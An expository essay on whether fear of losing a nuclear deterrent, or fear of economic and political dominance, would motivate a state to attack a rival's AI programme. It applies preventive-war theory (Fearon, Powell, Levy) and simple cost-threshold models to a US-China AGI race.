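# Fear of nuclear disarmament and fear of dominance as motives for attacking a rival's AI programme

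## What could a state fear from a rival's AI programme?

Writers on AI and international security have asked whether a nuclear-armed state would attack a rival's AI programme rather than let the rival get far ahead. They usually have the United States and China in mind, since both have nuclear weapons and lead in AI development. Suppose that American companies were close to building systems that could do nearly all the work of scientists, programmers and military planners, and that China's leaders believed this. Beijing could negotiate, or wait and then try to copy or steal the technology. It could also try to stop the project by hacking the laboratories, sabotaging their power supply or, at the extreme, firing missiles at data centres. Washington would face the same choice if China were ahead.

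An attack on the territory of a nuclear power could end in nuclear war, so only a very serious fear could motivate one. It might be disarmament fear, the worry that AI will let the rival destroy or neutralise the state's nuclear forces, leaving it unable to retaliate. Or it might be dominance fear, the worry that the rival will outgrow the state's economy, penetrate its networks, outclass its conventional forces and manipulate its politics while its nuclear weapons still work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless activity. They add that a state might still run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage. How often a state would do so depends a good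 deal on which of the two fears is enough to make it attack.

### Nuclear deterrence and the ways to defeat it

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. When two opponents both have one, neither can start a nuclear war without bringing ruin on itself. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction (MAD). The number of warheads that would survive an attack matters more than the total number. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe the different ways states try to make sure enough would survive. The United States spreads its warheads over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone,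 while Russia and China also drive some of their missiles around on large trucks.

Lalwani names three ways to take away an opponent's second strike. An attacker could find and destroy all of the opponent's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and trucks. It could disable the command and communications networks so that the forces never receive the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. A disarming first strike is an attack that destroys or disables an opponent's nuclear forces so thoroughly that the opponent cannot retaliate. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine probably could not call the result a victory.

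### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike. A preventive attack uses force, sabotage or cyberattack now to stop a rival becoming more dangerous later, even if the rival has no plan to attack anyone. Bombing a laboratory because of what its AI might make possible in three years would be preventive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND counts assassination and psychological operations as preventive attacks, as well as missile strikes. Mueller also notes that a state may prefer none of these. China might choose to be a "fast follower" and let the Americans get there first because it expects to make better use of the technology, in which case an attack would only damage what its spies hoped to collect.

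Much of the AI literature uses "preemption" both for stopping an imminent attack and for stopping a rival from gaining a capability. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes the sabotage of AI projects as preemption and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action was preventive, because it was aimed at a weapon Iran did not yet have. The loose usage is understandable, because fear of disarmament can make the two hard to tell apart. If leaders thought a rival was weeks away from being able to destroy their nuclear forces, and likely to do so at once, they would see little difference between stopping the capability and stopping an attack. Fear of dominance does not have this effect, because economic or political subordination would take time.

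### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly how Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, define it. Mueller adds that it can improve itself without human help, and much of the strategic worry comes from that addition. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, mean by it AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now head of AI at Meta.)

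A state could fear what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. Critics have objected that the United States and China are only months apart, too close for either to gain a commanding lead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. They also say that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, rather than days or weeks, which would give a frightened rival time to act.

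A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a demanding version of the term, in which the holder prevails across every lever of power and can keep its position indefinitely. They observe that a state would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate, so no state could hold such an advantage over a nuclear power with a working deterrent. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, holds that the ability to disable every other state's arsenal at once, without unacceptable damage in return, would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but they think that believing in it could be enough to bring on a preventive attack, especially by leaders who expected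 the winner to threaten their country's survival.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

A state could become overwhelmingly powerful while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, which Hendrycks and colleagues call *subnuclear dominance*. *Strategic monopoly* is power that overturns the nuclear balance as well. Among the "superweapons" that Hendrycks and Khoja mention, next-generation drones and cyberweapons that wreck a country's infrastructure would give subnuclear dominance, so long as the victim's nuclear forces and their command links survived. Advanced anti-ballistic missile technology would point to strategic monopoly, because it is meant to stop retaliatory missiles. A means of finding and destroying submarines and mobile launchers would also point to strategic monopoly. Rendall and colleagues report that this prospect worries some analysts and not others.

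*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates how a strategic monopoly might come about. If, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as it does now, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's rate. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, and before the last one first deployed, detection science would be fifty years past the level expected for the end of that boat's service. This is a supposition, not a forecast, and it leaves out any progress the same AI might bring in making submarines quieter. But it shows why leaders might worry even about a deterrent that nobody has yet found a way to defeat.

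Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, illustrate subnuclear dominance by imagining a United States that has lost the AGI race but kept its nuclear arsenal. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and the AGI power could expect to win proxy wars almost anywhere it chose to fight them. However, Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington still cannot dictate to Moscow on matters Russia cares about enough. Winter-Levy argues that once both sides have nuclear weapons, contests depend more on "the balance of nerves" than on the balance of power. Nobody knows whether that would hold at an economic ratio of a hundred to one, or against a rival that could interfere in a state's politics at will.

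Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states would not tolerate either outcome, and on that basis they propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, beginning with mild measures and escalating if those fail. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), which threatens punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, rivals instead disable the project before it can produce anything to fear, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Motive is a further difficulty. MAIM is supposed to deter bids for dominance in general, but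 if only the loss of its nuclear deterrent would drive a state to serious sabotage, its threats against bids that left that deterrent intact would be weak.

### Four capabilities and the fears they raise

Hendrycks and his co-authors classify outcomes, but a list of capabilities better shows which AI developments would raise which fear. Mueller has compiled four hypothetical capabilities from the claims of people who expect a great deal of AGI, but does not vouch for any of them. The table sorts these capabilities by the two fears.

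| Capability | Disarmament fear | Dominance fear |
|---|---|---|
| Military and cyber offence that others cannot resist | Yes, if it reaches nuclear forces or their command links | Yes: defeat in conventional and proxy wars, crippled infrastructure |
| Strategic defences against attack, including large-scale nuclear attack | Yes: retaliation no longer gets through | Mostly as a result of disarmament |
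| Explosive economic growth | In time, by paying for the weapons and defences above | Yes |
| Information control over rivals' political systems | Barely | Yes |

Strategic defence is the clearest case of disarmament fear. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, even if some of the enemy's weapons survived. They add that a leading military power which expected others to acquire such defences might feel pressed to strike before it lost its advantage.

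Offensive cyber capability raises both the fear of nuclear disarmament and the fear of dominance, and it may be impossible to tell from outside which one applies. A cyberweapon that shuts down a power grid leaves missile submarines at sea with their missiles, but one that corrupts the system for sending launch orders could keep the submarines from firing without touching them. Goldstein and Salib observe that the weapons themselves are not networked and cannot be hacked directly, but they allow that the launch-order systems might be open to attack. A government that learned its rival had broken into its military networks would not know how far the intruder had got.

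AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a rival's explosive economic growth could give a state reason to fear nuclear disarmament as well as dominance. It estimates that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford the vast building programme that a disarming strike would require, and a state with weaker AI would struggle to put up countermeasures in time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think the weaker state could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike. Hardening seems cheaper than the attacker's task, but a growing gap in wealth would reduce that advantage, and leaders looking ten years ahead might see growth itself as the start of disarmament.

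Of the fears on the list, information control is the closest to a pure fear of dominance. A nuclear arsenal offers no obvious way to counter a campaign that slowly wins over a country's public and officials, and the country may not notice the campaign. This fear is also one of the more doubtful on the list. James Fearon, a contributor to the same volume as Mueller, considers it fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities to want whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead.

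A state might also attack because it feared that nobody would control the AI its rival was building. Hendrycks and Khoja think this risk would give even the leading state's allies reason for grave concern. The fear doesn't depend on the rival's power, and a secure nuclear deterrent doesn't relieve it.

### What hangs on the answer

Goldstein and Salib argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, international security is in grave danger whoever wins. Both cases concern what the technology can do, but the chance of an attack also depends on which outcomes leaders would risk a nuclear war to avoid.

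Suppose that only the fear of nuclear disarmament would lead a state to attack a rival's AI programme. Then a secure deterrent removes most of the danger of attack, and if Fearon is right that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, well-protected arsenals can stay secure. States could lower the risk by familiar means, such as quieter submarines, hardened command links and decoys, and the leader in AI could help by leaving its rival's nuclear forces alone. Some danger would remain because, as Mueller stresses, leaders act on what they believe, and they might wrongly believe that a disarming strike was close. They might also protect their forces in reckless ways. Goldstein and Salib mention "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically, and giving more people the authority to launch. Either would make an accidental or rogue launch more likely.

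If the prospect of dominance would be enough to motivate an attack, none of those measures removes the motive. A government could be certain that its submarines would survive and still conclude that it had to act before its rival's economy, cyber forces and political reach left it with nothing but those submarines. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage. That advantage would not depend on anyone losing a warhead. The leading state would have to persuade its rival that it would not use the advantage to subordinate the rival, which is much harder to demonstrate than the survival of a submarine.

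## When does fear of a future loss make attacking look better than waiting?

The leading state could promise never to use its AI to subordinate anyone. Its leaders might mean it, but they or their successors could break the promise once they were strong enough. Political scientists call a rising state's inability to bind itself a commitment problem, and the modern theory of preventive war is based on it. The theory predates worries about AI and mostly treats power as a single quantity. It is therefore not enough to determine whether disarmament or dominance is the stronger motive, though it does show what a frightened government would have to compare.

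### Why a bargain should usually beat a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Whatever division of territory or influence a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. Fearon illustrates this with two people who must divide $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

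The same reasoning applies to two states, A and B, that dispute a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B. A prefers any share larger than p − c_A to war, and B would rather let A have any share smaller than p + c_B than fight. The divisions between these two limits form the bargaining range, which widens as the losses from war grow, so it should be very wide between nuclear powers. Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the stake, with side payments if necessary.

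Even when two states are unequal, there is a range of bargains that both prefer to war. If A is much stronger, the range moves towards A's preferred outcome, but B still does better to accept a poor bargain than to fight and probably lose. A state can therefore be weak for decades without having a reason to attack. It is harder to explain why a change in relative strength should lead to war, since the rising state wants peace while it is still weak and has good reason to offer concessions.

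### The commitment problem

Fearon's answer is that the concessions B most needs lie in the future, when A will no longer have to make them. In the model, A is rising and B is declining. In every period A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period, then rises to p₂ and stays there. The symbol δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that each state gives to the next period compared with the present one. From the second period on, A will push B to the point where B is only just willing to accept, which means taking a share of p₂ + c_B(1 − δ). B can see this coming. The most A can do to buy B off is to hand over the whole stake for one period, and even that is not enough if

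δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side measures how far power is about to shift. The right side is B's loss from war, reduced for two reasons. First, B suffers that loss only once, whereas it would live with the peace for ever. Second, A will later use the threat of war to extract the equivalent of that loss, so keeping the peace now spares B less than the full amount.

Suppose that A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and that war reduces B's payoff by 1. If δ is 0.9, holding the whole stake for ever is worth 10. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning that 10 and loses 1 by fighting, so its expected payoff is 4. If B accepts peace, it gets the whole stake in the first period but only a tenth of it in each later period, which is worth 1.9. So B attacks, even though A has offered everything it credibly can.

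The formula holds only while A's later demand is less than the whole stake. In the example, if war did more than 4 units of damage to B, B would do better to enjoy the stake for one period and then surrender all of it than to fight. Nuclear war would surely do that much damage. A nuclear power that feared decline would therefore have no reason to start an all-out war. It might instead look for an attack that would probably stay limited, such as sabotage or a strike on a few data centres.

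In Fearon's model, B may attack because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, even if it never expects A to attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great leverage over an economy that depended on it. Dominance fear is therefore an ordinary case of the theory. B may have good reason to attack even if it understands A's intentions perfectly and A has no wish to conquer anyone, because a stronger A will benefit from demanding more.

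B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting A's larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack now. A secure nuclear arsenal lets B commit to fighting an invasion, but not to fighting over lesser issues, where its position can still decline, as in Goldstein and Salib's South China Sea example. If B lost the arsenal, it would lose the commitment on invasion as well.

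The rising state might avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon compares this to classical European diplomacy, in which states that gained territory were supposed to allow their neighbours compensating gains. An AI leader might share its models or accept limits on its computing power, but it might not be able to do so convincingly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It treats the commitment problem as a larger source of danger than the other cause Fearon identifies, that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve.

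### How large and how sudden the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces preventive wars, preemptive attacks and some wars over strategic territory to the same mechanism: power shifts faster than any credible bargain can compensate for. Let B now stand for the total present and future value of what two states dispute, rather than for one of the states. M₁(t) is the least that the rising state can guarantee itself at time t, for example by fighting, and M₂(t) is the same for the declining state. Bargaining fails if

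δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Nothing a rising state could credibly promise will satisfy a declining one if the rising state's gain in strength from one period to the next is larger than what the two states together save by not fighting.

For preventive war between patient states, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stake that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the stake, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 40 per cent, the increase must exceed about 67 points. If it would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough, because a state's chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points.

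The speed of the shift matters because the condition applies to each period separately. Suppose war would destroy 15 per cent of the stake, which puts the threshold at about 18 points. A rise of 30 points in one period would cause a war. If the same rise came in three steps of 10 points, no step would reach the threshold, and the states could adjust their terms after each one. An intelligence recursion could produce the whole rise in one period.

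Powell's model of first strikes helps explain what distinguishes the fear of being disarmed. In the model, a state's chance of winning rises by f if it attacks first and falls by f if its opponent does, and war destroys a share d of what is at stake. Peace between patient states breaks down if 2f(1 − d) > d. Secure second-strike forces prevent this by keeping d high. A disarming capability would raise f and, for the side that used it successfully, greatly reduce the destruction. The vulnerable state would know that waiting gave its opponent the chance to strike first. Economic growth, however fast, does not by itself create this pressure to strike first.

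Levy, in *Preventive War*, adds that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it carries the rival across an important military threshold. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example, and gaining the ability to disarm another nuclear power would presumably be a second. Levy also suggests that leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise may judge by how fast it is rising. A fast rise also leaves less time to find allies or build weapons. A declining state is more likely to fight when there are only two leading powers, because it has few strong allies to turn to and no third power waiting to exploit its losses. An AI race between the United States and China looks dangerous on all these counts.

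### Programmes that a rival cannot see

Fearon's rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its rival can observe the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. That threat is credible only if the rival would lose more from the shift than from a preventive war. If the investment is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that a weapons programme exists.

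Satellites can photograph data centres but not the work inside them, and companies build data centres mainly for commercial reasons. A government could count every new data centre in a rival's territory and still not know whether the models there were answering customers' questions or designing better sensors for finding submarines. It would also struggle to use the threat of attack as Debs and Monteiro describe, because it would have to tell the rival which investments to avoid, and the same computers serve both commercial and military purposes.

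### An illustrative rule

The conditions above concern whole wars. An attack on an AI programme would more likely be a limited act with some chance of turning into a catastrophe, and a simple rule can represent that. The rule is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out much that Burdette and Demelash and others consider in their work on AI. A state attacks if

p × s × D > c + e × L

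Here p is the chance that the rival's programme succeeds if left alone (no longer the chance of winning a war), s is the chance that the attack stops it, and D is the loss that the attacker would avoid. On the other side, c is the direct cost of the attack, including any retaliation short of nuclear war, e is the added risk of nuclear escalation, and L is the cost of a nuclear war. Dividing both sides by s × D gives the threshold p*, the probability above which attacking is better than doing nothing:

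p* = (c + eL) / (sD)

An overt missile strike might have a direct cost of 5, add a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war and have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the programme. Covert sabotage might have a direct cost of 1, add a 1 per cent risk and have a 20 per cent chance of success. The table gives p* for three sizes of loss, assuming nuclear war has a cost of 100 in both cases.

| Loss avoided (D) | Overt strike | Covert sabotage |
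|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.125 |
| 30 | Above 1: never attack | 0.33 |

A loss of 100 might represent permanently losing the nuclear deterrent, 80 severe and lasting subordination with the deterrent intact, and 30 something milder or reversible. Lowering the loss from 100 to 80 raises the threshold for an overt strike by about ten percentage points, which is probably less than the uncertainty in any intelligence estimate of the rival's progress. At 30, a strike would prevent an expected loss of at most 18 but cause the attacker an expected loss of 25, so it is not worth making even if the rival is certain to succeed.

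Sabotage remains an option at every level of loss, even though it fails four times out of five, because the attacker gives up so little by trying it. Mueller makes a similar point in Kreps and colleagues, arguing that even a minuscule chance of success is little reason to refrain if the attacker gives up little by trying. This is a problem for a defender who hopes to discourage sabotage by making it difficult. Halving its chance of success would double the thresholds in the right-hand column, but they would still be low for the larger losses.

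The results depend heavily on L. In the table, nuclear war is no worse than permanent disarmament. If leaders thought it five times as bad, the expected cost of the overt strike would rise from 25 to 105. That exceeds even a loss of 100, so they would never order one. The threshold for sabotage would rise from 10 to 30 per cent at a loss of 100, and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile at a loss of 30. When the direct cost is small enough to ignore, the rule reduces to e < p × s × D/L. Leaders who thought the threatened loss half as bad as nuclear war, and gave their attack a 30 per cent chance of preventing it, should accept an added nuclear risk only if it is below 15 per cent.

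Waiting also carries nuclear risks, so e counts only the risk that the attack adds. The risks of waiting are probably greater when a state expects to lose its deterrent, because it might take reckless steps to protect its forces. If so, e is smaller for a state that fears disarmament, and attacking early looks better to it than to a state that fears only dominance.

### Losses that a state can reverse

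The size and permanence of a feared loss matter more than whether it is called disarmament or dominance. The first row of the table assumes that the state never gets its deterrent back. If it instead has a 70 per cent chance of restoring the deterrent by countermeasures before the rival can exploit the gap, the expected loss falls from 100 to 30. An overt strike, which was worthwhile at a 42 per cent chance of rival success, is then never worthwhile. The same government would have more reason to attack if it faced economic and political subordination that it could not reverse and counted as a loss of 80.

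Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues suggests that a cyberattack that cut a nuclear force off from its commanders would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But countermeasures can be expensive. Powell describes another route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If the rival's AI kept finding ways round each new countermeasure, the weaker state would have to keep paying for more, and attacking might come to look cheaper.

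Dominance can also be more or less permanent. A lead that a fast follower could close in five years might be worth no more than the 30 in the bottom row, while a lead that kept growing could be worth much more than 80. Levy expects permanent shifts to provoke attacks more readily than temporary ones, and thinks that a declining state has less reason to fight if it can rearm, find allies or revive its economy. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy says the strength of the motive depends partly on how fast a state expects to decline, how inferior it expects to become and how likely it thinks a future war is. A state with a secure deterrent could expect a steep decline and still think a future war unlikely, which on this account would weaken its motive without removing it. But Levy also calls it an unexplored question whether military, economic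 or technological power shifts frighten states the most.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait and decide later. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence. If the two sides reach no deal, the state attacks only once the rival seems about to succeed. Much then depends on chance, because the rival may get the weapon before anyone notices, or the state may attack a programme that had made less progress than it believed.

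Waiting is valuable because leaders may learn that a strike is unnecessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threatened loss is 100, the rival has an even chance of success, and leaders will know for certain within a year whether it will succeed. The overt strike described above would have an expected benefit of 30 today and a downside of 25, for a net gain of 5. If the leaders wait, there is a 50 per cent chance they will learn that the programme will fail, in which case they will do nothing. Otherwise they will strike, with an expected benefit of 60 and a downside of 25, for a net gain of 35. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 17.5, which is better than attacking today even though the rival's chance of success is already above the 42 per cent threshold.

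Attacking becomes the better choice if the opportunity is likely to disappear. In this example, that means the strike's chance of success would fall during the year from 60 per cent to below 35 per cent, or the leaders would think the warning was more than 71 per cent likely to come too late. Either might happen with AI, because the rival could copy its models to many sites or move them underground, and a self-improving programme might go from promising to finished in a few months.

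Waiting too long is much more dangerous for a state that fears nuclear disarmament than for one that fears dominance. Once a state loses its deterrent, it can no longer resist what its rival does next. If it then attacked the rival's data centres, it would risk a nuclear response that it could not answer. A dominated state keeps its deterrent and can still refuse demands that threaten its survival. It has more time to see whether the rival's growth is leading to the subordination it feared, and to look for a way to catch up. If the two losses are equally large, fear of disarmament therefore gives a state a stronger reason to act by a particular date.

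Even so, a dominated state may lose its less damaging options. It could still threaten nuclear war, but a rival with far better AI would probably be good at defending its networks and catching saboteurs. The covert attack that would mean a loss of 1 today might be impossible in three years, and the state would then have to submit or make a nuclear threat over an issue that hardly justified one. In Bas and Coe's model, once the rival has its weapon, the other state offers the rival better terms and no war follows. A government that foresaw this kind of peace might sabotage the rival's programme while it still could.

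### What the rule leaves out

Engineers can rebuild data centres and retrain models, so few attacks would stop an AI programme for good. Levy notes that a strike may not be worth the risk if the target can recover within a few years. The value of a delay depends on what the attacker does with the time. Suppose two extra years would raise a state's chance of restoring its deterrent from 70 to 90 per cent. A successful attack would then cut the expected loss from 30 to 10, a gain of 20. That gain could never justify the overt strike in the example, and it would justify sabotage only if the rival had a better than even chance of success.

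The rule also leaves out bargaining, which is where Fearon's argument begins. In a paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe argue that a state will give up its nuclear programme only if refusing would lead to a damaging conflict. They expect deals either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to offer the state more, even though the threat of immediate attack backs it up, and a state that expects such an offer will turn down an early one. If AI worked the same way, the leader in the race might have reason to keep going until its rival was almost ready to attack, which would be a dangerous way to reach a deal.

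Every term in the rule is an estimate. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress towards AGI precisely, and errors in the estimates may not cancel out. Psychologists have found that people tend to take greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and Levy suggests that this makes preventive war more appealing to leaders who believe their state is declining. Such leaders might order an attack even when they estimate that the rival's chance of success is below p*. The same bias could affect leaders who fear either disarmament or dominance, as long as they see the future as a loss.

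Domestic politics often favours waiting. A leader who orders an attack faces the consequences at once, whereas a successor may face the consequences of doing nothing. Levy thinks this could make elected leaders more reluctant than autocrats to fight preventive wars, but does not think that democracies never fight them. Levy also cannot name a war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Two governments with the same fears and the same estimates might both cross the threshold and only one of them attack.

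## Why might only the loss of a nuclear deterrent justify an attack?

In the theory of preventive war, a state that falls far enough behind can expect its rival to take whatever it wants. But even a poor and weak state can make an invasion too dangerous to attempt if it has nuclear weapons. Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in 1995, builds on this point in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues and concludes that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does not warrant a preemptive attack. His conclusion is compatible with the theory of preventive war, because a working nuclear arsenal limits how bad a peace the declining state must accept.

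Fearon claims that a state with a working nuclear deterrent does not stand to lose enough to justify an attack, and that AGI will probably not take the deterrent away. Someone who accepted the first claim but rejected the second would expect attacks on AI programmes only once arsenals came under threat.

### Hurting a country without defeating its army

Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument in the 1960s that nuclear weapons are revolutionary more because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than because of the size of the explosion. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on whether it had enough soldiers, tanks and aircraft relative to its enemy, and therefore on its population and economy. A state that can destroy several of an invader's cities does not need to match the invader in any of these.

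North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, a state this weak would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, but North Korea's own nuclear weapons now protect it. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet these have not noticeably helped it make Kim Jong Un stop building weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at a thousand to one. If AI raised that to ten thousand to one, it is hard to say what more Washington could demand.

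The North Korean example has limits. Fearon notes that Seoul is close enough to the border for conventional missiles to devastate it, so the North would be dangerous to invade even without nuclear weapons. And although North Korea shows that a government can survive when its rivals are vastly richer, leaders in Beijing or Washington, who are used to shaping events far beyond their borders, might still find such a position unbearable.

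### An auction in risk

Nuclear-armed states can still come into conflict with each other. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome and the stronger party may win even if it cares less. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to bid more tends to win. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

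A little algebra shows why wealth counts for so little. Suppose that a state gains v by standing firm instead of giving in, and that a nuclear war would cost it L. If standing firm carries a nuclear risk of r, it is worth doing as long as (1 − r)v is greater than rL, which means that the most risk the state should accept is

r* = v / (v + L)

The formula does not include the size of the economy or the army. Suppose a government values its own survival at 100 and would lose another 100 in a nuclear war. It should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. A much richer rival that would gain only 5 by overthrowing that government, and would lose 100 in a nuclear war, should accept less than 5 per cent. If an AI boom made the rival even richer, it would have more to lose and would not care more about the dispute.

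In a real crisis, neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, and each has reason to exaggerate its own tolerance. A rich state can also use its conventional forces to seize something quickly and leave its opponent to decide whether to escalate. But when its government's survival or its territorial integrity is at stake, the defender will nearly always accept more risk than the attacker. Winter-Levy describes this as an upper bound on coercion.

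### What this implies for the race to AGI

If neither wealth nor superior conventional forces let a state conquer a nuclear power, AGI will not change that just by providing more of both. Fearon writes that new weapons and higher productivity do not translate through military action into "territorial or government control". The loser of the race would be poorer than the winner and perhaps far worse armed, but it would still govern itself. AGI might also provide new ways to hurt a foreign population from a distance, which would add to a situation where each country already holds the other's people hostage with nuclear weapons.

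The United States and China therefore have little reason to take extreme measures out of fear that the other will develop AGI first. Fearon considers two of the dangers analysts cite most often, a sudden "wonder weapon" and a general shift in the balance of power, and finds neither likely enough to warrant a preemptive attack or an intensive arms race. This would change only if AGI made possible either a disarming first strike or a perfect or nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack.

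*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. The winner could not dominate the other countries, at least if they acted together, and they might catch up in time. At worst, adversaries might fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to undermine a country's survival. A working nuclear arsenal is meant to prevent this.

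The case for preemption looks much stronger if one ignores the losing state's nuclear arsenal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the AGI race, assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the loser completely in every domain and that the loser will have no credible second strike. On that assumption, holding back makes a state no safer. Fearon would reject the assumption, since North Korea has fallen far behind its rivals economically and technologically but can still strike back.

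One objection to arguments like Fearon's is that superintelligence could do things nobody has thought of. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, discussing policy becomes pointless. Every defence would have an imaginary counter, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Even racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust their own government with them. This is a fair complaint about method, but it does not show that the unknown capabilities will not appear. Fearon concedes that if AGI enabled highly effective mind control over leaders and officers, there might be no answer to it, though such a world would have worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

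### Where the others differ from Fearon

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also say in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI's economic and military benefits will not let one nuclear power completely dominate another as long as deterrence lasts. If deterrence fails, they say, a state could become unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce. They add that technological superiority does not reliably produce political control even over opponents without nuclear weapons, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The United States also had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons.

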